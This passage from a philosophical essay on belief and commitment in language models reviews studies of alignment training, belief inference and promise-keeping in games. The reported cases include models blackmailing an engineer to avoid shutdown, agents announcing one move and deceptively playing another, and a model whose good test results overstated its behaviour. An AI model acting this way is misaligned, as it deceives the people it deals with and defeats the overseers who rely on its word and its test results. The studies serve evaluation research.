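Peters also argues that if someone asserts something but seems unconvinced, we hesitate to say they are even committed to it. That is plausible for beliefs but less so for promises, because people are still committed to promises they make half-heartedly. The shop doesn't have to settle which comes first, since Peters agrees that shaping makes people easier to read.

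### From a complaint to a change in behaviour

Suppose a new human assistant at the shop charges a customer too soon. On the regulative view, five steps lead from what others attribute to her to more regular behaviour:

1. **Attribution.** The manager takes her to know that customers have to confirm first, and to be bound by that rule.
2. **Expectation.** He relies on her to wait, and she knows it.
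3. **Sanction.** When she charges someone early, the customer complains and the manager asks her to explain.
4. **Self-correction.** She refunds the money and takes more care.
5. **Greater regularity.** The following month she waits, even with customers who never heard about the complaint.

Attributing a belief to a language model can affect the model only if the attribution reaches it as text. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes tests in which researchers stated a belief in the prompt, sometimes in a single sentence. With the most effective prompt, all ten models' choices shifted towards that belief, by 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points. The beliefs included being worthless or unlovable, so the result may not carry over to a belief such as "I always wait for confirmation". Still, telling a chatbot that it is careful might make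 it slightly more careful, much as telling children that they are tidy can make them tidier.

An expectation also has to be in the text to affect the chatbot. The shop's system prompt puts the manager's expectation into every conversation, but a customer's unspoken expectation has no effect. Expectations also influence the human assistant through her feelings, because other people's resentment or approval matters to her. McGeer adds that creatures that don't understand themselves as having minds can't regulate themselves by norms, so McGeer might say that the chatbot merely complies. That would matter to someone deciding whether to blame the chatbot, but someone predicting its behavior only needs it to comply.

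A customer's complaint becomes part of the model's context, but whether this makes the model more predictable depends on how it handles corrections. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, recalls that GPT-3 would often give in when a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. A chatbot that accepts every correction is hard to predict because its answers depend on what each customer insists on.

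An apology isn't good evidence of self-correction either. When asked for a room with no elephant, some image generators drew an elephant, apologised when the user objected and then drew another. Fleig-Goldstein notes that newer models handle such requests better but still make comparable mistakes.

Even when the chatbot corrects itself, the improvement usually ends with the conversation, as in Leighton's example of the Australian capital. A complaint can prevent only a second early charge in the same conversation. If every customer makes only one purchase, the chatbot will charge about as many customers early next month as it did this month, no matter how many complained.

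A human assistant who learns a lesson from one customer remembers it with the next, but someone has to arrange this for the chatbot. A note in its stored memory might help the customer who complained. A new line in the system prompt, explaining that enthusiasm isn't confirmation, would affect its replies to all the shop's customers. Training could change the model wherever people use it.

People also arrange their surroundings to help themselves do what they have decided to do. De Bruin (2016), in *First-person Folk Psychology*, describes a smoker who has decided to stop but keeps failing. His partner suggests he ask his friends not to give him cigarettes. De Bruin, drawing on McGeer, counts this as self-regulation, although the smoker has to look at himself from outside and predict when he will give in. A chatbot that wrote itself a note after a complaint, and consulted it before the next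 charge, would be doing something similar. If the manager writes the note, the chatbot may become just as predictable, but it is the manager who has responded to the complaint.

### Training on written specifications

Language models come closest to lasting regulation when they are trained on documents that describe how they should behave. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that an earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than on judging situations.

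In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such training at Anthropic. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal or avoid being shut down by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer over an affair. The researchers first trained a model on generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary conversations so that it could act as a chatbot. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories didn't target the test situations. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

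Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on examples that included reasons. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced situations much like the tests and did nothing wrong. The average rate of misconduct across three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on three million tokens of advice to *users* facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the transcripts that resembled the tests.

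This fits McGeer's picture, in which people learn norms by giving and hearing reasons as well as by copying. It doesn't show that the model acts for those reasons, because explanations may just make it clearer what behaviour the examples share. The clearest evidence that good test results can lead a predictor to expect too much of a model comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

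A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, as Kripke pointed out about addition. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can influence which rule a model picks up. In their toy example, one model first trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both models then trained on the same conversations expressing those preferences, and each generalised along the value in its own documents. For the shop, this suggests that a model trained to wait for a "yes" might behave differently with gift cards depending on what it had learned about why waiting matters.

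Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model that behaved worse after training on documents about badly behaved AI, but only in situations close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI used different documents and reports on a single model. They do suggest that developers can't assume a document will change a model's conduct without measuring the effect.

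Even when training works, its effects may weaken in new situations. *Training language models on first-person reactions* also covers models that learned a belief while playing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. These models chose that belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and new setting, but the effect was only 44% to 88% as large as in the original setting.

Training on a specification is also a one-sided way of holding something to account. In the practice McGeer describes, people correct one another and can dispute the norms. A developer writes the specification and decides when the model has learned it well enough. Complaints from the shop's customers affect the model only if the developer hears about them and acts on them.

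Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's comparison of people to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape, with very different twigs and branches inside. Training similarly makes a language model behave like a conscientious assistant, but the model's different internal workings still affect where it fails. Fleig-Goldstein mentions that models can have trouble using information from the middle of a long text. A chatbot might therefore forget a promise it made halfway through a long conversation while remembering trivial remarks from the beginning, a pattern few people would expect from a human assistant.

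### Testing for commitment to a norm

Fleig-Goldstein proposes using such failures to find out whether a system has what he calls a *normative commitment*, which differs from a commitment in Brandom's sense. The borrower who never repays his friends is still bound by each promise in Brandom's sense, but he probably has no normative commitment to repaying his debts, because he makes no real effort to repay them.

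According to Fleig-Goldstein, a system has a normative commitment to a goal if and only if it has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards that goal. A system has this capacity if, when its constraints change, it adjusts its approach so that it still does as well as the new constraints allow. A constraint is any fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as a limited memory or a misleading sentence in its context. An experimenter can test for the capacity by choosing a goal, making it harder or easier to achieve, and seeing whether the system adapts. GPT-4 passed a small test of this kind when it stuck to 3 + 3 = 6 under pressure. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that it had a genuine but limited commitment to rational norms.

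Such commitments come in degrees. Let F(x) be the set of constraints under which system x fails to adapt. Then a is more strongly committed than b if

F(a) ⊊ F(b),

which means that b fails everywhere a does, and somewhere else as well. Suppose one chatbot charges early only when customers are enthusiastic, and another does so both with enthusiastic customers and in long conversations. The first is more strongly committed to waiting. But we can't rank it against a third that fails only in long conversations, even if long conversations are so rare that the third chatbot hardly ever charges anyone early. The measure is therefore different from the 7% that interests the predictor.

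The test can also separate two explanations of the same failure. Fleig-Goldstein imagines two vegans who would both eat meat if starving on a desert island. One thinks this would be wrong but lacks the willpower to refuse. The other thinks veganism doesn't apply to emergencies. Strengthening their willpower might change what the first one does, but not what the second one does.

The engineer could try a similar test on the shop's chatbot by giving it more time to reason before each charge. The chatbot may understand confirmation correctly but overlook the rule when an eager customer hurries it, or it may count enthusiasm as confirmation. Extra time should make early charges rarer if it overlooks the rule, but should make little difference by itself if it counts enthusiasm as confirmation. Telling it that enthusiasm isn't confirmation would be a poor test, because that could stop the early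 charges in both cases.

This makes normative commitment partly an empirical matter. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that reliably identifying beliefs inside a model will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, whereas experimenters can already change a model's circumstances and observe what it does. He even says that an observed pattern of adaptation *entails* a limited commitment, and that only the extent of the commitment remains uncertain. But the entailment holds only if meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment, which no experiment can establish. The experimenter also needs to know the best possible performance under each constraint, and so relies on a standard of rationality, as the predictor does.

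Fleig-Goldstein accepts that even a toaster could have a weak commitment to toasting if it fetched bread when it ran out and ordered more online when the bread box was empty. But nobody could say the toaster had broken its word, because it never gave it. The borrower is bound despite lacking the toaster's capacity to adapt. So the test can't show what the shop's chatbot has promised, but it could show whether the chatbot adapts when keeping the promise gets harder.

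Fleig-Goldstein would also have us judge failures by their causes. Some constraints excuse a failure because the system can't reasonably overcome them. With others, the system can be blamed, but the failure is forgivable because the system can improve. If it can't improve enough even after others point out its mistakes, it isn't competent to be held responsible. If a chatbot charged a customer early once and then corrected the problem for good, the failure could be forgivable. If it kept apologising and then charging the same customer early, it would be a candidate for losing its access to payments, which Fleig-Goldstein would regard as a response to incompetence rather than a punishment.

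## Experiments on predicting models from attributed beliefs

The predictor at the shop attributes beliefs to the chatbot, hoping to predict how it will treat customers unlike any in the transcripts. Researchers can test this method by inferring what a model believes from some of its answers and using that to predict others. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They quote the interpretationist definition of belief but leave open whether it is correct, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that any model believes anything.

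### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case, each with an unknown that is either true or false. In the medical cases, the model read a short patient profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man who doesn't smoke and has no diabetes or high blood pressure. In the Werewolf cases, the model read part of a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, the model read about two conditions in a social science experiment, and the unknown was whether the first had produced the higher average result.

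There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked for a likelihood: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The other 12 added a rule for deciding, worded in three ways and set at four levels. At one level the three wordings amounted to this:

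- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

Anyone who wants the best average result should switch from no to yes at a probability of one third under all three wordings. If a correct yes gains *r* points and a mistaken yes loses 1 point, the switch should come at a probability of 1/(*r* + 1).

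Smolin and Wilder then assume that the model has a single degree of belief in each case, written *z*, which runs from 0 to 1. This is the *latent belief*, and they infer it because no one can observe it. They allow the probability that the model states to vary around *z*, so a model with a *z* of 0.3 might say 25% on one occasion and 35% on another. For each decision, the chance of a yes rises with *z*:

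logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each decision has its own α, which reflects how readily the model says yes, and its own slope, β, which reflects how sharply its answer changes with its belief. Under the formula, only *z* links the 16 answers to a case. If something else also links them, the predictions will be less accurate.

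The slope has to be positive for *z* to work like a belief. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and without a limit like this each pattern could have its own value of *z*. That would explain no more than saying that the chatbot always wants to do whatever it did. Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions, one with two latent numbers for each case and one in which the logit of a yes didn't have to follow a straight line. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

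They estimated the αs and βs from about four fifths of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance and R². Concordance is calculated from pairs of patients where a model accepted a bet on one and declined the same bet on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the accepted bet had the higher predicted chance of being accepted, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

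For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores roughly followed a general ranking of the models' capabilities. Some of the weaker models' scores may be too high, because Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which they couldn't read all 16 answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra.

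These scores alone don't show that the predictor needs a belief. Someone who has seen a model answer hundreds of similar prompts could learn its habits for each kind of prompt. Smolin and Wilder therefore also tested the formula on kinds of decisions it hadn't been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three wordings and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three kinds of case. They also held out a wording and a kind of case together, for instance by predicting bets about werewolves from thresholds and costs in the medical and scientific cases. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 in these tests and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate. The strong models' results are better evidence for attributing beliefs, because a list of separate habits wouldn't help predict answers to an unfamiliar wording.

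### How a belief turns into a choice

To predict unfamiliar decisions, Smolin and Wilder used a version of the formula that applies to every wording. It compares the belief with the threshold τ that the prompt implies:

logit P(yes) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Suppose a model has a belief of 0.6 that a patient is ill, and a prompt offers it a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so anyone maximising expected points should accept. The threshold is 1/3, the belief at which the bet is worth 0 points on average. The odds of illness are 1.5 according to the model's belief and 0.5 at the threshold, a ratio of 3. If α is 0, the formula raises this ratio to the power β to get the odds that the model accepts.

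| Slope (β) | Odds of accepting | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 0.99 |

The belief and the bet are the same in every row, but the rows differ in how reliably the model makes the choice that fits them, which is the subject of the rationality assumption. With a slope of 0, the belief doesn't help predict the choice, while with a slope of 4, the predictor can treat the model as almost perfectly rational about this bet. We use the slope as a measure of the rationality assumption only for illustration, and Smolin and Wilder don't describe it that way.

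The same arithmetic applies to the shop. Suppose the system prompt tells the chatbot to charge a card only if it is at least 95% sure the customer has confirmed, and the chatbot is 80% sure about a customer who has written something enthusiastic. It would charge about 17% of such customers with a slope of 1, and about 0.2% with a slope of 4.

A model with a steep slope can still fail to follow its instructions, because α can move the point at which it switches. If β is 4 and α is −4, the model accepts the 2:1 bet more than half the time only when its belief is above about 0.58. At a belief of 0.6, it accepts about 60% of the time. A predictor who knows α and β can forecast the model's choices well, even though the model often turns down a bet that would pay on average.

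Smolin and Wilder found shifts like this in weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to say yes when the prompt described the choice as a bet. The shifts were largely absent from the strongest model they examined, whose answers also switched between no and yes closest to the thresholds in its instructions. They don't call the shifts irrational, since a model that avoids bets may just be averse to risk.

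### What a stated probability leaves out

Asking a chatbot how sure it is takes less work than inferring its belief from 15 other answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the full method's predictive performance. Smolin and Wilder measure performance as concordance above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. For example, if all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.88, its share would be 0.38/0.40, or 95%. Weak models' stated probabilities summarized their beliefs much less well, and those beliefs also had less influence on their choices.

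Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's decisions reflect information missing from its stated probabilities. In four medical settings, they asked a model for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. They then applied Wilder's condition, which can be tested without knowing the model's preferences. Under this condition, once we know the model's belief, its decision should give us no further information about the patient's health.

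Yamin and colleagues predicted the diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the decision and measured how much the error fell. The decisions contained information beyond the stated probability, though only a little for the strongest models.

A small fall in the error can hide a large difference between patients. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 20% chance of disease but order tests for only 50 of them. Suppose 15 of those 50 turn out to be ill, compared with 5 of the others. The model's choice of whom to test evidently reflects information that its 20% estimate doesn't, since the tested patients were three times as likely to be ill. Yet knowing whom it tested lowers the mean squared error only from 0.16 to 0.15, or about 6%.

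The latent belief seems to leave out less information. Smolin and Wilder measure leftover information differently, and the 100 imaginary patients would score 25% on their measure. The highly capable models they tested averaged below 5%. Smolin and Wilder infer *z* from all 16 answers, including the decisions, so *z* will already include much of the information found only in a model's decisions.

A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass Yamin and colleagues' first test, because its decisions would carry no information. They therefore also require that, as the stated probability of illness rises, decisions shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder build the same condition into their formula by making the slope positive.

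A model that can report a belief may not be able to explain it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models chose between options as if they weighted each attribute, but had limited ability to report which attributes drove their choices. A model could therefore give a useful probability that a patient is ill, then attribute it to the patient's age when blood pressure had mattered more. The engineer could rely more on the shop chatbot's "80% sure" than on its explanation.

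### Reasoning before answering

Because of sampling, a model may reason differently each time it considers the same case. Smolin and Wilder used this to measure how much beliefs differ between instances of the same model. They took 30 cases of each kind and had each model reason about each case five separate times, without asking it for a number. They then asked about the probability at the end of each piece of reasoning and sampled five answers. This gave 750 answers for each model and kind of case.

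About half of the variation in the 25 answers about a patient went with the reasoning that the model had already produced. If the reasoning made no difference, the answers would vary just as much within each group of five as between the groups. The models were Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, so the share could be different for the strongest models. The share also doesn't measure how widely the answers varied. If all 25 lay between 18% and 22%, half of that variation would hardly matter to anyone deciding whether to screen the patient.

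In a second test, Smolin and Wilder predicted some of an instance's answers from its others, then tried to predict the same answers from ones that followed different reasoning about the same case. Answers from the same reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin, but the others were still of some use, presumably because much of a model's knowledge comes from training.

Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs belong to a model, an instance or a persona. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle this, but their result helps a predictor choose between forecasts. Before the shop's chatbot starts to reason about "great, that's the one I want", the predictor has to average over everything it might think. Once it has written that the customer seems to have agreed, she should expect it to charge the customer early, even if other instances given the same message would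 have waited.

### Betting against a stated belief

Other researchers have found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured confidence in up to three ways: by asking the model for it, by reading the probabilities the model gave to answers such as "true" and "false", and by repeating a question to see how often the answer stayed the same.

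In one experiment the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues first measured each model's confidence. Then they gave it the market's probability and $100 to stake, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side favoured by its own confidence in more than 79% of cases, and some, including the GPT models, chose the opposite side more often than not.

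A preference for caution can't explain this, because a cautious bettor stakes less, or nothing, but doesn't take the worse side. The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, so they might reasonably have moved their estimates towards it. That would also make their bets smaller without reversing them, unless their estimates moved past the market's probability.

Some of the failures could come from a simpler mistake, which is to bet on the likelier outcome whatever the market probability. If a model thinks an event is 70% likely and the market probability is 80%, the better bet is that it *won't* happen, because a yes is overpriced. Pal and colleagues tested whether the models could handle a bet by offering them one on a fair coin at a market probability of 25% or 75%, and all but Gemma 2 9B chose the right side every time. But neither side of a fair coin is likelier than the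 other, so this test couldn't detect a model that always bets on the likelier outcome.

The models' bets were at least consistent with each other. The side a model took when told to maximise its money correlated at about 90% with the side it took under a rule that rewards more cautious stakes. Something stable guided the bets, even if it wasn't the confidence that Pal and colleagues measured. They find it plausible that none of their three measures captures the belief a model acts on, and equally plausible that a model has no fixed confidence to capture.

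Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions with a search tool that would always return the right answer, and told them to use it only if unsure. They scored each model on whether it searched more often as its confidence fell, without requiring it to search at any particular level of doubt. On a scale from −1 to +1, most models scored above zero but well below 1. Mistral scored about zero when it stated its confidence as a number.

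In the third experiment, a simulated user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give up its doubtful answers more readily than its confident ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models. Prompting the smaller models to end each answer with a statement of confidence raised their scores by 0.19 on the repeated-answer measure, but by only 0.01 on the token-probability measure.

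*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses "commitment" to mean how settled a model is on its answer, not whether the model is bound by it. Reported confidence that tracks commitment in this sense may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, but it may still help someone predict whether the model will change its answer.

Developers often check instead whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it calls 70% likely are right. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, calibration had an average correlation of only 0.17 with acting consistently, so testing calibration alone would have revealed little about whether a model acts on its confidence. Accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.51, but both figures are imprecise because the experiments covered only seven models.

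*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Models estimated their chances of success at various tasks and decided whether to take on contracts for them. Their decisions were approximately rational, given their own estimates. The standard was looser than Pal and colleagues' in one respect, because it required only that the decisions make sense for an agent that prefers more money to less, however cautious.

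### Changing a belief when evidence arrives

A belief should also change by the right amount when new evidence comes in. After seeing two early charges, the predictor at the shop used Bayes' theorem to conclude with 98% confidence that the chatbot counts enthusiasm as confirmation. The theorem gives the probability someone should hold after new evidence, and researchers can test whether a language model's own probabilities follow it.

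In early 2024, language models' probability judgements were often inconsistent with one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that these judgements broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's do. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

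In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in new evidence. For each, they measured the "information processing gap", which is how far the model's change of belief departed from the change that Bayes' theorem gives for the model's own probabilities. Some methods left almost no gap. With others, the models seemed to follow learned rules of thumb, which often led to better results on the tasks than exact calculation.

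This can happen when a model's assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose the shop's chatbot assigns a 50% probability to a customer having confirmed, and wrongly treats customers who have confirmed as four times as likely as others to write something enthusiastic. After an enthusiastic message, Bayes' theorem raises the probability to 80%. If enthusiasm is actually no evidence of confirmation, the right probability is still 50%. A chatbot that only went up to 65% would be more accurate but less coherent, because its update would not match its own assumptions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world.

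A predictor therefore has to distinguish coherence from success. If she assumes that the chatbot updates perfectly, she will expect it to be 80% sure and to charge enthusiastic customers more often than it does.

### Why the results differ

These studies measure different things, and only some of their results are in real conflict.

| Study | What stands for the belief | What coherence requires | Finding |
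|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | A number inferred from several answers | It predicts the model's other answers | High for strong models, much lower for weak ones |
| Yamin and colleagues | A stated probability | Decisions reveal nothing more about the outcome, and shift with the probability | Imperfect, with small gaps for the strongest models |
| Pal and colleagues | Confidence, measured in three ways | Bets, searches and changes of answer follow from it | Frequent failures, including by strong models |
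| Chen and colleagues | Probabilities before and after new evidence | Changes follow Bayes' theorem | Depends on how the model takes in the evidence |

Part of the disagreement comes from how coherence is defined. Suppose a model says an event is 60% likely but always turns down a 2:1 bet on it. This is a mistake given its stated belief and the expected payoff. But if the model accepts such bets whenever it says 75% or more, Smolin and Wilder's formula can fit that threshold and predict its choices accurately. They think even some of the weaker models have degrees of belief in this sense, though not as probabilities on the usual scale.

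The models matter as well. When Smolin and Wilder tested weak models, they found the incoherence that others had reported, and their strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is more recent than any that Pal and colleagues used. General ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than far smaller models. The two studies share no models, so no one knows how Pal and colleagues' seven models would have scored on the 16 prompts.

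The tasks also differed in how much the models reasoned, which could matter a great deal. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every probability and every decision. One of Pal and colleagues' prompts for measuring confidence told the model to respond only with "T" or "F", although their models normally reasoned at length when answering a user. If reasoning can change a stated probability as much as the branching experiment suggests, some models may have formed a new belief after Pal and colleagues measured their confidence, and acted on that. This wouldn't explain the poor results for confidence that models stated in words, unless those statements also came with less reasoning than the bets.

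Results can also depend on whether researchers collect a model's answers in one conversation or in several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models follow basic rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of all possible answers should add up to 1. Models often broke these rules when the researchers collected the probabilities in separate conversations, but the stronger models mostly followed them within a single conversation. The study also found that models that answered without reasoning failed to update accurately, even in a simple setting.

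### Single choices and whole conversations

Smolin and Wilder report results for single decisions about one true-or-false unknown and leave other kinds of task for future work. Whether a customer has confirmed is such an unknown, so their method could suit the shop chatbot's decision about whether to charge her. It is less suited to a long exchange in which the chatbot has to work out what the customer wants, which of three lamps she means and whether she has changed her mind.

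Models' beliefs appear to follow Bayes' theorem less closely as an interaction goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models' beliefs changed during games with the changes that the theorem requires. The two were close at first but drifted apart over time, both for the beliefs that models stated and for those read from their internal activity. More accurate beliefs may not lead to better predictions. In *BayesBench*, Samanta (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters as evidence accumulated over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring what lay behind the evidence, but weren't reliably better at using it to predict what would come next.

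None of these experiments tests whether a model is bound by anything. Some prompts do contain a rule, such as to vote against a player if the probability that he is a werewolf is at least one third. When a model with a belief of 0.6 votes to spare him, Smolin and Wilder can record that it switches at the wrong probability. They don't ask whether the model had accepted the rule or would admit to having broken it, and they don't need to know this to predict its votes.

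The scorekeeper would also object little to many of the inconsistencies. Yamin and colleagues collect probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that one can't influence the other. If each instance is a separate speaker, then an instance that puts the chance of disease at 60% and another that puts it at 30% disagree as two doctors might, and neither has contradicted itself or owes anyone a correction. But if the shop's chatbot told one customer both that she had probably confirmed and that she probably hadn't, she could ask it to withdraw one of the statements, even if the engineer could have predicted both.

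## Experiments on whether models do what they say they will do

A model can have coherent beliefs and still break its word, so the experiments on belief don't show whether the chatbot will wait for the shop customer's confirmation. Other researchers have tested this more directly, by having a model say something that would commit a person who said it, then observing what the model does. They have compared the moves models announce in games with the moves they make, their stated values with their choices, and their predictions of their own behavior with how they behave.

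A predictor needs to know when a model will breach its commitments, as well as how often. Suppose two chatbots each charge early in half of all conversations, one whenever the customer pays by gift card and the other at random. The first chatbot's breaches are *systematic*, so if the predictor attributes to it a desire to take gift-card payments quickly, she can say in advance which customers it will charge early. She can predict only the frequency of the second chatbot's *erratic* breaches. Rerunning one conversation ten times would distinguish the two, because the first chatbot would charge early in all ten runs or in none, depending on how the customer pays, while the second would do so in about five.

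### Announced moves in games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games about cooperation. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Five diners gain $3 each if they all order the cheap dish and $2 each if they all order the expensive one. But whatever the others order, a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more.

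The prompt listed what the model and the other players had announced, and the model then chose its actual move. On average, models' moves differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

This figure is easier to interpret if we work out how a player who ignored its own announcement would score. Shi and colleagues covered every combination of announcements, so such a player would break its word half the time in the three games with two options, and five times in six in the three games with six options. If each game has equal weight, the average is

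(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) / 6 = 2/3, or about 66.7%.

GPT-5 mini scored 66.7% in groups of three, four and five players. Most of the other models scored lower, so their announcements seem to have influenced their moves only a little.

The breaches were largely systematic. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, 38.4% when they would gain at the group's expense, and 19.3% when both they and the group would lose. Someone could have predicted much of this by attributing to the models some regard for the other players and a desire for money, since the prompt instructed them to maximise their payout. Breaches that hurt everyone are harder to predict, and Shi and colleagues suggest that some were failed gambles or reasoning errors.

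Their method also makes erratic breaches hard to see, because each model answered every scenario five times and only its most common answer counted. In a two-option game, a player that broke its word at random in 7% of its answers, as often as the shop's chatbot charges early, would appear to break it in only about 0.3% of scenarios.

It is also doubtful that these models had promised anything, because Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same ones. People aren't bound by promises that others make in their name without permission.

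In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and they made about 126,000 moves. When all five agents ran on the same model, each model made 1,000 moves per game. The table shows five of these model-game pairings.

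| Model and game | What the agents did | Announcements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | Announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Diner's Dilemma | Announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | Mostly began to keep their word after one round | 100% in the first round, 6% in the second, then 12% to 28% |
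| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | Usually planned to keep their word, even when they later broke it | 10% in the first round, 33% to 38% by the fifth |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Weakest Link | Kept every announcement | 0% |

GPT-5.2's breaches in the Diner's Dilemma are systematic, and a desire for money predicts them. Llama's are just as regular, but it is harder to say what desire they served. Llama's breaches also raised everyone's payoff, by 2.99 per round for each Llama agent and 2.00 for each GPT agent. Few diners would object to them, but a scorekeeper would still record them as breaches, along with GPT-5.2's.

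Claude kept every announcement it made in the Weakest Link game, but this is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Players choose how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. If all five announce the same effort and the others keep to it, a player can only lose by doing something else. A player who wants money would therefore act the same way as one who wants to keep its word. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost to spare the whole group a larger loss, Claude broke 61.9% of its announcements.

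The private plans often predicted the agents' moves much better than the announcements did. In the Diner's Dilemma, over 96% of GPT-5.2's and Llama's breaches followed the agent's plan. However, the prompt repeated the plan to the agent just before its final choice, so the plan may have helped cause the move it predicted. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the plans did little to predict GPT-5.2's breaches, only 4.5% of which were planned. Shi and colleagues call the rest impulsive, but impulsive breaches may still follow a pattern. An agent that has offered to volunteer, then hears two others offer, can gain by backing out. We could test this explanation by sorting the breaches by what the other players had announced.

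When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. The scorekeeper's count of breaches fell to zero because the models changed their announcements to match their orders. A predictor who expected expensive orders would have been right throughout.

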